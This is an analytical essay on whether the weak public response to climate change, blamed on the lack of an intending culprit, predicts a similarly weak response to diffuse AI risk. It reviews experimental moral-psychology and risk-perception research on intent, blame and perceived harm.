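# Threats without a culprit: does the weak response to climate change predict the response to AI risk?

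## The claim that a threat without a culprit raises little alarm

An agentless threat is a danger that nobody appears to intend. Climate change is the usual example. Billions of people burn coal, oil and gas for heat, transport and electricity, and the warming is a side effect. Several psychologists and philosophers think the public response to climate change has been weak partly because people react strongly to enemies, and climate change has none. The same reasoning may extend to artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the harms that researchers fear from it would also build up without anyone intending them. Whether it does depends first on whether the explanation is right about climate change, which is less settled than its popularity suggests.

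Much of that popularity goes back to a newspaper article. In 2006 an editor at the *Los Angeles Times* asked Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard University, why people who give up smoking and save for retirement, and so evidently care about the future, were not more upset about global warming. Gilbert described the call in a blog post on the website of his publisher, Random House, *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). He wrote that he was not sure he had ever consciously thought about the question before, but that the answers came quickly. In the article, *If only gay sex caused global warming* (2006), Gilbert proposed that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that have four features, and that terrorism has all four while global warming has none.

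Gilbert first argues that people respond more strongly to threats that someone intends. Humans are social animals, and he thinks they became obsessed with one another because their survival depended so heavily on working out what others wanted and planned. He says people worry more about anthrax than about influenza because an anthrax attack is deliberate. By his figures, anthrax kills almost no one in a typical year, while influenza kills between 250,000 and 500,000 people. If lightning had brought two airliners down on a New York skyscraper, he supposes, few people could name the date. He also argues that if a brutal dictator had inflicted climate change on the United States, fighting it would be the nation's top priority.

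The next feature is moral offence. Every society has moral rules about food and sex, but none has a moral rule about atmospheric chemistry, so global warming does not make people feel insulted or disgusted enough to act. Another feature is nearness in time. People duck a flying baseball within milliseconds, but the ability to plan for dangers they cannot yet see is recent by evolutionary standards, and they use it unevenly. The last feature is sudden change. Los Angeles drivers put up with traffic that worsened over decades, but Gilbert thinks they would have shut the city down if it had worsened that much in a day.

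Gilbert reports no experiment in this essay, and his examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Anthrax attacks are deliberate, but they are also rare and unfamiliar, while influenza returns every winter, so the lack of a culprit may not be why influenza causes less alarm. The lightning strike is hypothetical, and his judgment about it is a plausible guess. More importantly, global warming lacks all four features by his own account, so it can't show which of them matters. A reader could accept nearly everything in the article and still think that the weak response is due mostly to distance in time and very little to the lack of a culprit.

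### The blamelessness of unintentional action

The philosopher Dale Jamieson had already made a related point in 1992. *Responsibility in the Commons* (Vogel, 2015) quotes him as writing that "conventional morality would have trouble finding anyone to blame" for the harms of climate change, since no one had intended them. Jamieson was concerned more with moral concepts than with the brain. People learn what responsibility is from cases in which one person's act hurts another person nearby, and then try to apply the idea to harm on a planetary scale.

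The psychologists Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff made the main scholarly case for the claim in *Climate Change and Moral Judgement* (2012), a review in *Nature Climate Change*. They argue that climate change fails to trigger the quick moral intuitions that make people feel they must act, and they give six reasons. The problem is abstract and hard to grasp. Nobody causes it on purpose. People who suspect they are at fault play down the evidence to avoid guilt. Uncertain forecasts leave room for wishful thinking. Political camps hold different moral values, and climate change has become one camp's issue. Most of the victims live far away or have not been born yet.

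They call the second of these the blamelessness of unintentional action. They argue that moral judgement is most sensitive to deliberate wrongs. In experiments, people do condemn an unintended harm less harshly than an equally bad harm that someone meant. A person who drives to work or heats a house does not mean to warm the planet, and everyone knows this. So onlookers see no transgression, the driver feels no fault, and the anger or guilt that would normally push people to right a wrong does not arise, even if they all accept that the damage will be great.

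Markowitz and Shariff's mechanism is blame, whereas Gilbert's is threat detection, the way an enemy's plans capture attention. Gilbert treats moral offence as a separate matter of taboo. Either mechanism could be real without the other. Markowitz and Shariff also cautioned that researchers still had to find out what people believe about intent behind climate change, a caveat that people who repeat the claim tend to leave out. The laboratory work showed how people judge a harm when the experimenter tells them whether someone meant it, but not whether people see climate change as intended.

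Markowitz (2012), in *Is climate change an ethical issue?*, surveyed 922 American undergraduates. Forty-five per cent said without reservation that climate change was a moral or ethical issue, a quarter said it was not, and about 30 per cent were unsure. The weak moral reaction is therefore real in this group, though far from universal. Students' beliefs about what causes climate change predicted whether they intended to act, entirely through a sense of personal obligation. These results are compatible with the claim about intent but do not test it, because the predictive belief concerned what causes climate change, not whether anyone intends it.

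In *Climate Change, Responsibility, and Justice* (2010), Jamieson starts with an ordinary theft and changes it case by case. A set of college course notes, *Dale Jamieson, Climate Change (=CC), Responsibility, and Justice*, lists the cases in order. In the first, Jack steals Jill's bicycle. In the second, he is one of many strangers who each take one part of it. In the third, he takes one part from each of many bicycles, including Jill's. In the fourth, he orders a used bicycle on another continent and sets off a chain of events that ends with Jill losing hers. In the fifth, he lives centuries before Jill and uses up a material needed to make bicycles. The sixth combines these changes, so that many people who don't know each other, acting independently, leave many future people in another part of the world without bicycles. Climate change resembles this last case, in which there is little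 basis for blaming anyone.

The sequence is persuasive, but intent is never the only thing that changes. The cases without intent also put Jack on another continent or in another century, so a reader whose indignation fades cannot tell whether the missing intent or the distance is responsible. Jamieson also admits in a note that he is assuming people's sense of urgency fades as a problem moves away from the familiar case, and that this assumption deserves investigation.

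### From climate change to AI

People who worried about AI came across the newspaper article almost at once. On 5 July 2006, three days after it appeared, James Hughes sent the full text of Gilbert's piece to a mailing list on existential risks, which are dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Within hours Tyler Emerson had forwarded it to SL4, a list whose members discussed superhuman AI. Neither man added a comment, so the episode shows interest and no more. The argument that one can build from the article concerns what may be called diffuse AI risk: harm that builds up from many AI systems and institutions together, each pursuing some measurable goal such as profit or clicks, with no single system or person aiming at the damage. It runs like this:

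1. People respond with more alarm to a danger when they think that someone intends it.
2. People do not think that anyone intends climate change.
3. This lack of perceived intent explains, at least in good part, why the response to climate change has been weak.
4. People will not think that anyone intends diffuse AI risk.
5. Therefore the response to diffuse AI risk will also be weak.

Premise 1 is a matter for experiments. Premise 2 is about what people believe, so the facts about anyone's actual motives do not settle it. If most people thought that oil companies meant to wreck the climate, the premise would be false even if the companies had no such intention. People readily see intent in side effects. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes a well-known experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which a company's chief executive starts a profitable programme and says that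 he does not care at all about harming the environment. Most people said that he harmed it intentionally.

The argument depends most on premise 3. It is a causal claim about the politics of whole countries over decades, and the weak response to climate change could also be due to the other three features on Gilbert's list, the other five challenges on Markowitz and Shariff's, or the cost of cutting emissions. If premise 3 is false, the climate case no longer supports any prediction about AI, though premise 1 might still support a modest one.

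Premise 4 is plausible only because it is narrow. It would be implausible if it covered AI takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals seize control from humans, because there the machine itself is the enemy. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) call a threat "charismatic" when people treat it as having almost supernatural powers. Their main example is Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. They call climate change uncharismatic and fear that people will worry too much about the machine and therefore too little about the climate. This is a conjecture, and they did not measure how much people worry about either threat. Still, it shows that one cannot simply apply the climate precedent to "AI risk" as a whole.

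Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is slightly too strong. Premise 1 implies only that a danger without a villain raises less alarm than the same danger with one, not that it raises little. A diffuse harm might still frighten people because it is sudden or close to home. Someone who loses a job to software this year is harmed now, not in the distant future, so AI could cause more alarm than climate change through Gilbert's third and fourth features, even if it causes no more through his first.

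Public calm about AI also has rival explanations. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, gives three psychological reasons why people respond badly to warnings of extinction, none of which is the lack of a culprit: they avoid reminders of death, they misjudge exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with anything that lacks a personal reference point. If these reasons are sufficient, people would respond to AI risk as weakly as the argument predicts even if the lack of a culprit had no effect.

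### Four meanings of "agentless"

The claim has also changed as people have repeated it. In 2006 Gilbert complained that global warming is not trying to kill anyone. In a 2019 NPR radio interview, *Why Climate Change Threats Don’t Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains*, he said more broadly that the brain is "especially attuned to threats from agents". According to the fuller transcript from Spokane Public Radio, the interviewer offered "people, creatures" as examples, and Gilbert agreed. Columbia Climate School's *Evolutionary Psychology of Climate Change* summarizes his view as being that climate change "lacks agency" and emerges from more nebulous interactions. The claim has at least four meanings, and saying that no one intends the harm is different from saying that no one is doing anything.

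*No one intends the harm.* To intend a result is to act in order to bring it about, not just to foresee it. On most accounts, climate change has no culprit in this sense. Philosophers contrast it with geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset warming. Heyward's *Intentional and Unintentional Climate Change* describes geoengineering as avowedly intentional. Yet even geoengineers would intend only a change in temperature, and any drought that followed would be a side effect.

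People dispute whether anyone identifiable is to blame for climate change. Jamieson (2015), in *Responsibility and Climate Change*, writes that "there is no specific enemy" and that no one in an economy built on carbon is blameless. But he also thinks that writers have greatly neglected the moral responsibility of firms. Yoweri Museveni, the president of Uganda, called climate change an act of aggression by the rich against the poor, which names a culprit and comes close to alleging intent. Campaigners can also persuade people to assign blame where they saw none before. Jamieson's example is the movement against slavery. In 1791 the pamphleteer William Fox told British shoppers that with every pound of slave-grown sugar they consumed two ounces of human flesh. If campaigners can change people's views of blame in this way, a threat that has no culprit today may acquire one.

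*No human caused it.* Climate change is not agentless in this sense, because people are heating the planet. People can cause harm without being to blame for it, as Jamieson shows with a man who has a seizure and breaks a friend's model aeroplane. But again, perceptions may differ from the facts. In a January 2009 poll that Jamieson cites, 44 per cent of American voters attributed climate change mainly to long-term planetary trends. To those voters, it must have seemed much like Gilbert's example of lightning, which no human causes.

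*Nothing visible is acting.* Carbon dioxide has no face or colour, and no one can watch it act. This sense differs from the previous one because no human causes a tiger's attack, but people can see the tiger attacking.

| Case | Does anyone intend the harm? | Is there an identifiable culprit? | Did humans cause it? | Is anything visibly acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijackers crash airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
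| Lightning downs an airliner | No | No | No | No |
| Climate change | No, on most accounts | Disputed | Yes | No |
| AI takeover | Yes, the AI | The AI, its makers or both | Yes, by building it | Yes |
| Diffuse AI risk | No | Disputed | Yes | Partly: single chatbots, but not the overall process |

Gilbert's comparison also cannot isolate the effect of intent, because the hijackers and the lightning differ on every question in the table. The relevant comparison for climate change and diffuse AI risk is between a harm that people cause on purpose and the same harm when they cause it by accident.

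### Kinds of alarm

"Alarm" also has several meanings. It can mean attention (noticing a danger, thinking about it and remembering it), worry (expecting something bad to happen), outrage (anger at a wrong), salience (how high people rank an issue among the problems they want dealt with) or action (a private sacrifice, a vote or a government budget). Gilbert uses all five in a few hundred words, as though they rise and fall together. His example of the forgotten date of the lightning strike is about memory, the anthrax example is about worry, and the missing moral rules are about outrage. He is discussing salience when he says that a war on warming caused by a dictator would be the "top priority", and action when he opens by complaining that Washington was spending billions of dollars on terrorism and essentially nothing on the climate.

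Agar and Vilaça make the same mistake. They rest their case on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear leaves less worry for older ones. But the sentence of hers that they quote in support is about people's limited attention. Attention is scarce because a person can only read so much in a day, but it doesn't follow that worry is scarce in the same way.

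Survey evidence suggests that it matters which kind of alarm one measures. Böhm, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Emotional reactions to climate change*, analysed interviews from June 2016 with about 4,000 people in France, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom, who rated several emotions about climate change from 1 to 5. Norwegians and Germans were about equally worried (3.01 and 2.99), but Norwegians were much less outraged (1.93 against 2.90). The Norwegians answered by telephone and the others face to face, which may account for some of the gap. In France outrage averaged 3.04, even though climate change supposedly gives people no one to be angry with.

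Earlier work by Böhm and Pfister gives a reason to expect such differences. They found that people feel moral emotions such as outrage and guilt when they attribute an environmental risk to human causes, and that these emotions are stronger when it is easier to blame an identifiable perpetrator. Worry and fear are about the expected damage and depend less on having someone to blame. If that is right, the lack of a culprit should reduce outrage first and may leave worry about the same. A poll that finds widespread worry therefore does not refute the claim, and people who feel little outrage may still be concerned.

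Outrage does not guarantee policy either. In the four-country survey, it correlated more strongly with wanting to penalise countries that refuse to join the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting warming (0.25), than with supporting higher fuel taxes and electricity prices (0.14). Guilt correlated more strongly than outrage with support for those price rises (0.29). These correlations are modest, come from a single round of interviews, and cannot show causation. Still, a culprit might well make people angrier about the climate without making them more willing to pay for a remedy.

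## How perceived intent changes the judgement of a harm

Premise 1 is that people respond with more alarm to a danger when they think someone intends it. Most of the evidence comes from narrower experiments, in which people read about a harm that has already happened, usually to one or two victims, and then judge the person who caused it. Intent has a large effect in many of these experiments, but the size of the effect depends on which judgement the experimenter asks for. People's judgements also depend a good deal on whether the person knew what would happen, which is a problem for the view that climate change looks blameless.

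### Wrongness, blame and punishment

The psychologist Liane Young has used a story about poison to separate what a person believes from what happens. In the story, Grace is visiting a chemical plant with a friend, who asks for sugar in her coffee. Grace stirs in some white powder from a container beside the coffee machine. The label reads either "sugar" or "toxic", so Grace believes the powder is either safe or poisonous. Whatever the label, the powder may actually be sugar or poison.

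| | The powder is sugar, and the friend is fine | The powder is poison, and the friend dies |
|---|---|---|
| Grace believes it is sugar | No harm | Accident |
| Grace believes it is poison | Failed attempt | Deliberate killing |

Young and Saxe (2011) found that people thought it much less wrong to poison a co-worker's coffee by accident than on purpose. *Mental states*, a review of this research by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), adds that people judge a failed attempt to be as wrong as a successful one. Innocent intentions excuse some acts less than others. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) reports that Young and Saxe's participants thought washing one's mouth out with urine by accident was only slightly less wrong than doing it deliberately. The lack of a culprit may therefore matter less when a danger disgusts people than when they think of it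 as an injury, but according to Gilbert, climate change does not disgust anyone.

If Grace knowingly serves poison, readers will assume that she also wants her friend dead, so her story doesn't show whether they are reacting to what she knows or to what she wants. The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, varied the two separately. In one of his eight stories, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds one of the pieces. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or does not, and she either thinks that the heat will reach it or does not. The partner either gets burned or happens to let go. Each story therefore had eight versions. Cushman asked 160 people how wrong the behaviour was and another 160 how much blame the person deserved, then calculated how much of the variation in the average answers each factor explained.

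| Factor | Share of variation in wrongness | Share of variation in blame |
|---|---|---|
| She believes that harm will follow | 62% | 50% |
| She wants the harm | 21% | 13% |
| The harm happens | 3% | 22% |

Whether anyone got burned made almost no difference to how wrong Jenny's behaviour seemed, but it explained more than a fifth of the variation in blame. Judgements of punishment also depended on both the person's state of mind and the result. Cushman gives the example of two men who drive home drunk and skid on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree and Peter hits a young girl. They seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet in Massachusetts Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter would face at least two and a half years in prison for manslaughter.

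Cushman thinks people judge harms through two mental processes. In one, they start from an action and consider what the person had in mind. In the other, they start from the damage and look for someone who caused it. Judgements of wrongness depend mainly on what the person had in mind, while blame and punishment draw on both processes.

When climate change floods a village, billions of people have each contributed an imperceptible amount to the flood. Markowitz and Shariff emphasise the lack of intent, but having so many contributors might reduce blame just as much. Cushman also found that when someone tries to cause a harm and fails, people blame that person less if the harm then happens another way than if it never happens. The other cause seems to reduce the blame, even though the person's intentions were just as bad. If this carries over to pollution, each firm may escape some blame because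 so many others pollute too.

A more serious difficulty for the argument is that, in the table, belief explained about three times as much of the variation in wrongness as desire did. Cushman finds this intuitive because it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisonous, even if you don't want to hurt anyone, whereas merely hoping that a harmless-looking cake is poisonous doesn't make it wrong to serve it. The people who run oil companies can know that their product warms the planet without wanting it to. If the public judged them as Cushman's participants judged Jenny, not wanting to do damage would only partly excuse them. The exact percentages are only a rough guide because they depend on how the stories describe each factor. Jenny thinks that one particular hand will burn, while few motorists think anything so definite about their own exhaust fumes.

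People also blame those who cause harm through carelessness. Nobes (2023) found that when an accident turns out badly, people blame the person more mainly because they infer greater negligence. They usually assigned heavy punishment only when they thought the person had been negligent and the outcome was also bad. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* points out that people can also blame someone for a harm he did not foresee if they think he should have. After decades of public warnings about climate change, a government or an energy company would struggle to plead ignorance. Unintended harms therefore range from unforeseeable accidents to harms that somebody knew about and went ahead with, and people judge them very differently.

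### When people think someone meant it, they see more damage

How much people prioritise a problem depends on how bad they think it is, as well as on what they think of whoever caused it. The claim about climate change would therefore be much stronger if intent made the same damage look larger. The Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested this in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013). In one experiment, 80 people read about a company that shares its profits with its staff. The chief executive makes a bad investment, and the employees lose part of their pay. Some participants learned that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose so that the employees would work harder for profits in future. The loss was the same, but participants who thought it deliberate rated the harm to the employees 39 per cent higher, according to Scientific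 American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

Employees whose boss has tricked them may really be worse off, since they have lost their trust in him as well as their money, so these participants' judgement could be defended. That defence does not work for a second experiment, which measured the harm in dollars. Fifty-five people read about a town with a severe water shortage, then saw costs flash up on a screen, such as $80 for lost medical supplies and $600 for lost crops. The costs came to $2,862. Participants who believed that a man had deliberately diverted the river estimated the total at $5,120 on average, 79 per cent too high. The comparison group's mean estimate was $2,753, about 4 per cent too low.

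People still overestimated the harm when Ames and Fiske offered them money for accuracy, and when they could enter punitive damages separately, according to *Intent to Harm*, a release from the Association for Psychological Science. That makes it unlikely that they were just inflating their estimates to punish the man.

Accounts differ on what the comparison group had read. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident. The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal the paper appeared in, describes a drought, and *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a blog post about the research, also gives lack of rain as the cause. The drought is more likely. If so, the groups' stories differed in whether a human had caused the shortage as well as in whether anyone had intended it. Gilbert's comparison of hijackers with lightning has the same flaw. Since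 people cause climate change without intending it, the company story is the better guide.

Where the same person did the damage either by accident or on purpose, Ames and Fiske also measured how much participants wanted to blame, condemn and punish him. This wish accounted statistically for the whole effect of intent on the damage estimates (full mediation). Ames and Fiske conclude that people who want to punish someone exaggerate the damage as they build a case against him. The statistics would also fit the reverse order, in which people first see greater damage and then want to blame someone for it. This is a real possibility, because Cushman found that people assign more blame when the outcome is worse.

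In a 2015 follow-up, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, Ames and Fiske tried to measure the wish to blame directly, partly by recording how much effort people put into blaming and how long they persisted. These measurements are better evidence that the wish exists than questionnaire answers would be, but they do not by themselves show that it comes before the magnified judgement of harm.

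Other researchers have found similar effects with different materials. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and people without legal training all rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones, although the two sets of stories covered an equivalent range of harm. The gap was wider among judges and attorneys, who rated the accidental harms lower than lay people did and the intentional ones about the same. *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* found that good intentions also reduce perceived harm. Participants rated the harm at 4.49 on average when the person's intentions were bad, 2.99 in a control condition and 2.32 when the intentions were good.

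Gonzalez, Jung and Critcher, in *Responsibility Amplifies Empathic Forecasts*, cast doubt on the explanation but not on the effect. People expected a video to stir stronger feelings in viewers who had chosen it than in viewers for whom a computer had picked it at random. They expected this even of pleasant videos, which nobody wants to blame a person for choosing. People may simply expect anything deliberate to have more impact.

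None of these later studies repeats the river experiment. That experiment had only 55 participants in two groups, so a few very high guesses could have raised the mean considerably. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

In the river experiment, the people who thought someone had meant the shortage made the mistake. Those who thought that nobody had meant it estimated the damage almost correctly, so the experiment gives no sign that people underrate a harm because it lacks a culprit. On this evidence, an unintended harm is at a disadvantage only when it competes with intended ones for limited money. Ames and Fiske make this connection to the climate themselves, suggesting that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism when some of the money would do more good against global warming or malnutrition.

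A small calculation gives an idea of how much an unintended harm might lose. Suppose that a town has $1,000 to spend on two equal harms, one deliberate and one not, and divides the money in proportion to the damage that people perceive. With the two mean estimates from the river experiment, the share of the deliberate harm is

5,120 / (5,120 + 2,753) ≈ 0.65,

or about $650. The other harm gets $350 instead of $500.

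This illustrates how misjudging the size of a harm can lead to a badly divided budget, even if the people who draw it up have no interest in punishing anyone, but it is not a forecast. The participants did not divide a budget, and each of them saw only one version of the story. Someone who had both lists of costs side by side could see that the totals matched, and officials can usually check written estimates. A sensible budget also depends on how much harm each dollar would prevent, which may have little to do with how much harm there is.

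The effect is also small compared with the gap Gilbert complained of between spending on terrorism and spending on the climate. A bias of the size Ames and Fiske found would split spending roughly two to one, so most of the gap he described must have another cause.

### Foreseen side effects

An experiment by Joshua Knobe suggests that Markowitz and Shariff are too quick to assume that people see no transgression in a side effect. For *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), Knobe approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and gave each of them one of two stories. In one, a vice-president warns the chairman of a company that a profitable new programme will harm the environment, and the chairman goes ahead because he cares only about profit. The other story is almost identical, except that the programme helps the environment. Knobe then asked whether the chairman had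 intentionally harmed, or helped, the environment.

He repeated the experiment with 42 people and a military story to check whether the result was specific to companies and pollution. In the story, a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill orders a squad to the top. He knows that this will move the soldiers into the line of fire in one version and out of it in the other.

| Story | Called the bad side effect intentional | Called the good side effect intentional |
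|---|---|---|
| Chairman and environment | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant and soldiers | 77% | 30% |

The chairman has the same aim, knowledge and indifference in both stories. Only the side effect differs, and most people call it intentional when it is bad and unintentional when it is good. Across the two experiments, participants gave the man an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad, but only 1.4 out of 6 for praise when it was good. According to *The Knobe Effect*, researchers have since found the same pattern with many other stories, in other cultures and in other age groups.

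This weakens the claim about climate change because the chairman closely resembles the people who run a coal or oil company. He wants profit and knows about the damage, but the damage is not part of his plan. On a strict definition he does not intend it, yet four out of five people in the park perceived the harm as intentional, and premise 2 depends on perception. An executive who has read the warnings about an AI product and releases it anyway would be in much the same position.

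Critics have argued that the result depends on how the question is asked. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010), by Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle, uses six studies to dispute that blame distorts judgements of intent. Participants who could choose between several descriptions rarely said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and preferred to say that he did so knowingly. This is a good reason to treat the 82 per cent with caution. The distinction between intentional and knowing harm matters less for the climate, because Markowitz and Shariff's argument depends on people finding the person blameless, and Knobe's participants also gave the chairman a great deal of blame.

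Still, people judge harm somewhat more leniently when it is a side effect. Cushman and Young (2011) present evidence that people judge a harm more severely when it is a necessary means to a goal than when it is a side effect, and that they do so because they see it as more intentional. In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues twice replicated an older finding that people think it more moral to cause harm as a by-product than to cause it directly, testing 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans online. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation in both groups, compared with 0.7 standard deviations in the original study. People therefore seem to judge a foreseen side effect more harshly than an innocent accident but less harshly than a deliberate injury.

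Some people may be less lenient than others toward an unintended harm. Kupfer and colleagues describe an American study in which strong partisans blamed a wrongdoer less after learning that he or she had acted by accident or for a good reason, but the drop in blame was smaller when the wrongdoer belonged to the opposing side. Likewise, people who already dislike oil companies may not blame them much less after hearing that warming is only a by-product.

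Knobe's chairman is also unusually easy to blame. He is one identifiable person, he has been warned, his decision is enough to cause the harm, and he says he doesn't care. A commuter who drives to work fits none of this, and real companies usually claim to care. The experiment counts against the idea that side effects are blameless in themselves. It doesn't show whether people will blame anyone for a side effect that millions of people produce together, most of them with some regret.

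People can apparently blame someone without much anger, at least when they are reading a short story about a stranger. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports three studies of stories like Knobe's, in which anger did not explain why people saw the bad side effects as intentional. Two of the studies found no relationship between anger and blame, and the third found a negative one. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, however, concludes from behavioural and neural evidence that emotion does lead people to see bad side effects as intentional. The disagreement matters for Markowitz and Shariff's argument, which relies on anger as well as blame.

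### Intent in ten societies

Gilbert argues that the response to intent evolved, which suggests that people everywhere should share it, but most of the evidence comes from large industrial societies. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) questioned 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a traditional rural community that they also class as Western.

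Participants heard stories in which someone strikes another person, poisons a village well, takes another person's bag or breaks a food taboo. Some versions specified whether the act was intentional or accidental, while others gave only a motive for or against it. Participants judged how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment and what others would think of him. Across all ten societies, an intentional or motivated act had five times the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning the well and only 1.5 for the food taboo, which fits Young and Saxe's finding about disgust.

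The effect of intent varied widely between societies. It was greatest in the two Western places, Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Intent had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Yasawa lies in a region where some societies discourage speculation about other people's reasons for acting. Of the four stories, the poisoned well is the most like climate change because it harms a whole community. In that story, intent made a large difference in both Western places and little or none among the Himba, on Yasawa and among the Hadza, who are hunter-gatherers in Tanzania.

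Barrett and colleagues reject the strong claim that people everywhere take a person's reasons into account in most moral judgements, especially judgements of harm. Their results support the weaker claim that such reasons play some part in every society. Even on Yasawa, people excused a man who struck someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire.

Not everyone accepts their emphasis on variation. Kupfer (2020) points out that people in all but one of the societies judged intentional wrongs to be worse. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, a reply on the website Cognition and Culture, the anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that a tendency can be universal and still show itself differently from place to place. Both points are fair, but they support only the weak claim that people tend to judge intentional wrongs more harshly.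 To explain the politics of whole countries, intent must have a large effect on judgement, and the size of that effect varied between the societies studied.

Research on how people come to excuse accidents also fits poorly with the idea of an ancient reflex. According to Kupfer and colleagues, three-year-olds often blame accidental and intentional harms equally, and children learn to consider intentions as they grow older. Adults judge accidents more harshly when they have to do another task at the same time, even though they still recognise them as accidents. Excusing an accident seems to take effort, and people who cannot spare it tend to judge by the damage. But Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which eight-month-old babies responded to what someone was trying to do. The ability to notice intentions may well be old and universal, even if the habit of excusing unintended harm is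 not.

These results do not refute Gilbert outright, because he was writing about how threats seize attention, and Barrett and colleagues asked about badness, punishment and reputation. Fear of a hazard may also depend on its cause in a way that moral judgement does not. The results count more against Markowitz and Shariff's version, which depends on moral judgement. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the heavy Western emphasis on intention may come from norms that developed within the last few thousand years. If they are right, the lack of a culprit should weaken moral reactions to climate change much more in places like Los Angeles than in places like Yasawa. A simple survey of the two would not settle this, because people on a Pacific island also have more to fear from the sea.

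## How the cause of a hazard changes fear of it

The people who judged Grace and Knobe's chairman were judging harm that had already happened. Climate change and AI worry people mostly because of harm still to come, and people can fear such harm without blaming anyone for it, as they fear earthquakes. Gilbert's version of the claim, that people fear a danger more when someone intends it, therefore needs its own evidence. Few experiments test this directly. More test whether people react more strongly to human-made hazards than to natural ones, which is a different question.

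### Dread and the unknown

Since the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues have tried to explain why people fear some hazards much more than others that kill as many. *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events* (Slovic and Weber, 2002) describes their method, the psychometric approach. Researchers give people a list of hazards, such as skiing, pesticides and nuclear power, and ask how risky each one is. They also ask about traits that might explain the answers, such as whether the hazard is new and whether people can control it. Many of these traits go together. For example, if people see a hazard as voluntary, they also tend to see it as controllable and well known. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding ratings that rise and fall together, reduces fifteen traits to two scales.

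| Scale | A hazard scores high if people see it as |
|---|---|
| Dread risk | dreaded, uncontrollable, a global catastrophe, fatal, unfairly distributed, able to kill many at once, dangerous to future generations, hard to reduce, increasing, involuntary |
| Unknown risk | impossible to observe, unknown to the people exposed, delayed in its effects, new, unknown to science |

Dread is the more important of the two. The more dread a hazard arouses, the riskier people think it is and the more strictly they want it regulated. Experts' risk ratings mostly follow the number of people a hazard kills in an average year. In one study of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

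Intent is not one of the fifteen traits. "Involuntary" sounds similar, but it concerns whether people choose to expose themselves to a hazard, not the motives of anyone who endangers them. Great dread also doesn't seem to require an enemy. The hazards that score highest on the dread scale are nuclear weapons, which a government would fire on purpose, and nuclear power, which would most likely do harm by accident.

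This is weaker evidence against Gilbert than it looks. Most of the 81 hazards on Slovic's map are things like bicycles, caffeine and elevators, which people rarely use to hurt each other. If intent barely varies across the list, factor analysis can't detect even a large effect of intent. Slovic and Weber were sure that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax attacks that followed would fall at the extreme high end of both of the map's scales, although they knew of no recent studies that had checked. They could have reached that view without considering intent, since such attacks are also catastrophic, unfamiliar and beyond the victims' control.

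### The same damage from people and from nature

Nuclear power and floods differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the cause. A better method is to keep the damage the same and change only its cause. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) did this in four experiments in *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards*, using outcomes such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill. People judged the same outcome to be worse when humans had caused it than when nature had, and their feelings while judging statistically accounted for the whole difference.

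Siegrist and Sütterlin also gave people identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power, and participants still judged nuclear power more negatively. Humans build both and intend neither to do harm, so neither human cause nor intent can explain the difference. People seem to interpret new information about a technology through their existing feelings about it.

The cause of a threat matters less when people are asked how much they would pay to address it. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay to prevent or remedy threats to public health or the environment, and attributed the threats to either human or natural causes. People offered significantly more when the cause was human, "though the effect was not large". Across 16 issues, the average amounts closely followed ratings of each threat's importance,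 so they may reflect people's attitudes more than what they would really pay. Even so, willingness to pay is a closer measure of political priority than a rating of how bad a threat seems.

The most detailed figures are about injuries. In *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011) asked 185 people, mostly American undergraduates, to compare ten pairs of equally severe misfortunes, one with a natural cause and the other with an artificial one. A second group of 91 people said which misfortune in each pair outraged them more. The percentages below are for six of the pairs.

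| Misfortune (natural or artificial cause) | Artificial is scarier | Natural is scarier | Artificial causes more outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg (hiking or car accident) | 86% | 10% | 69% |
| 30 elderly people die (heat wave or carbon monoxide) | 82% | 9% | 69% |
| Puncture wound (dog bite or stabbing) | 77% | 12% | 66% |
| Town evacuated (volcano or power plant accident) | 62% | 14% | 82% |
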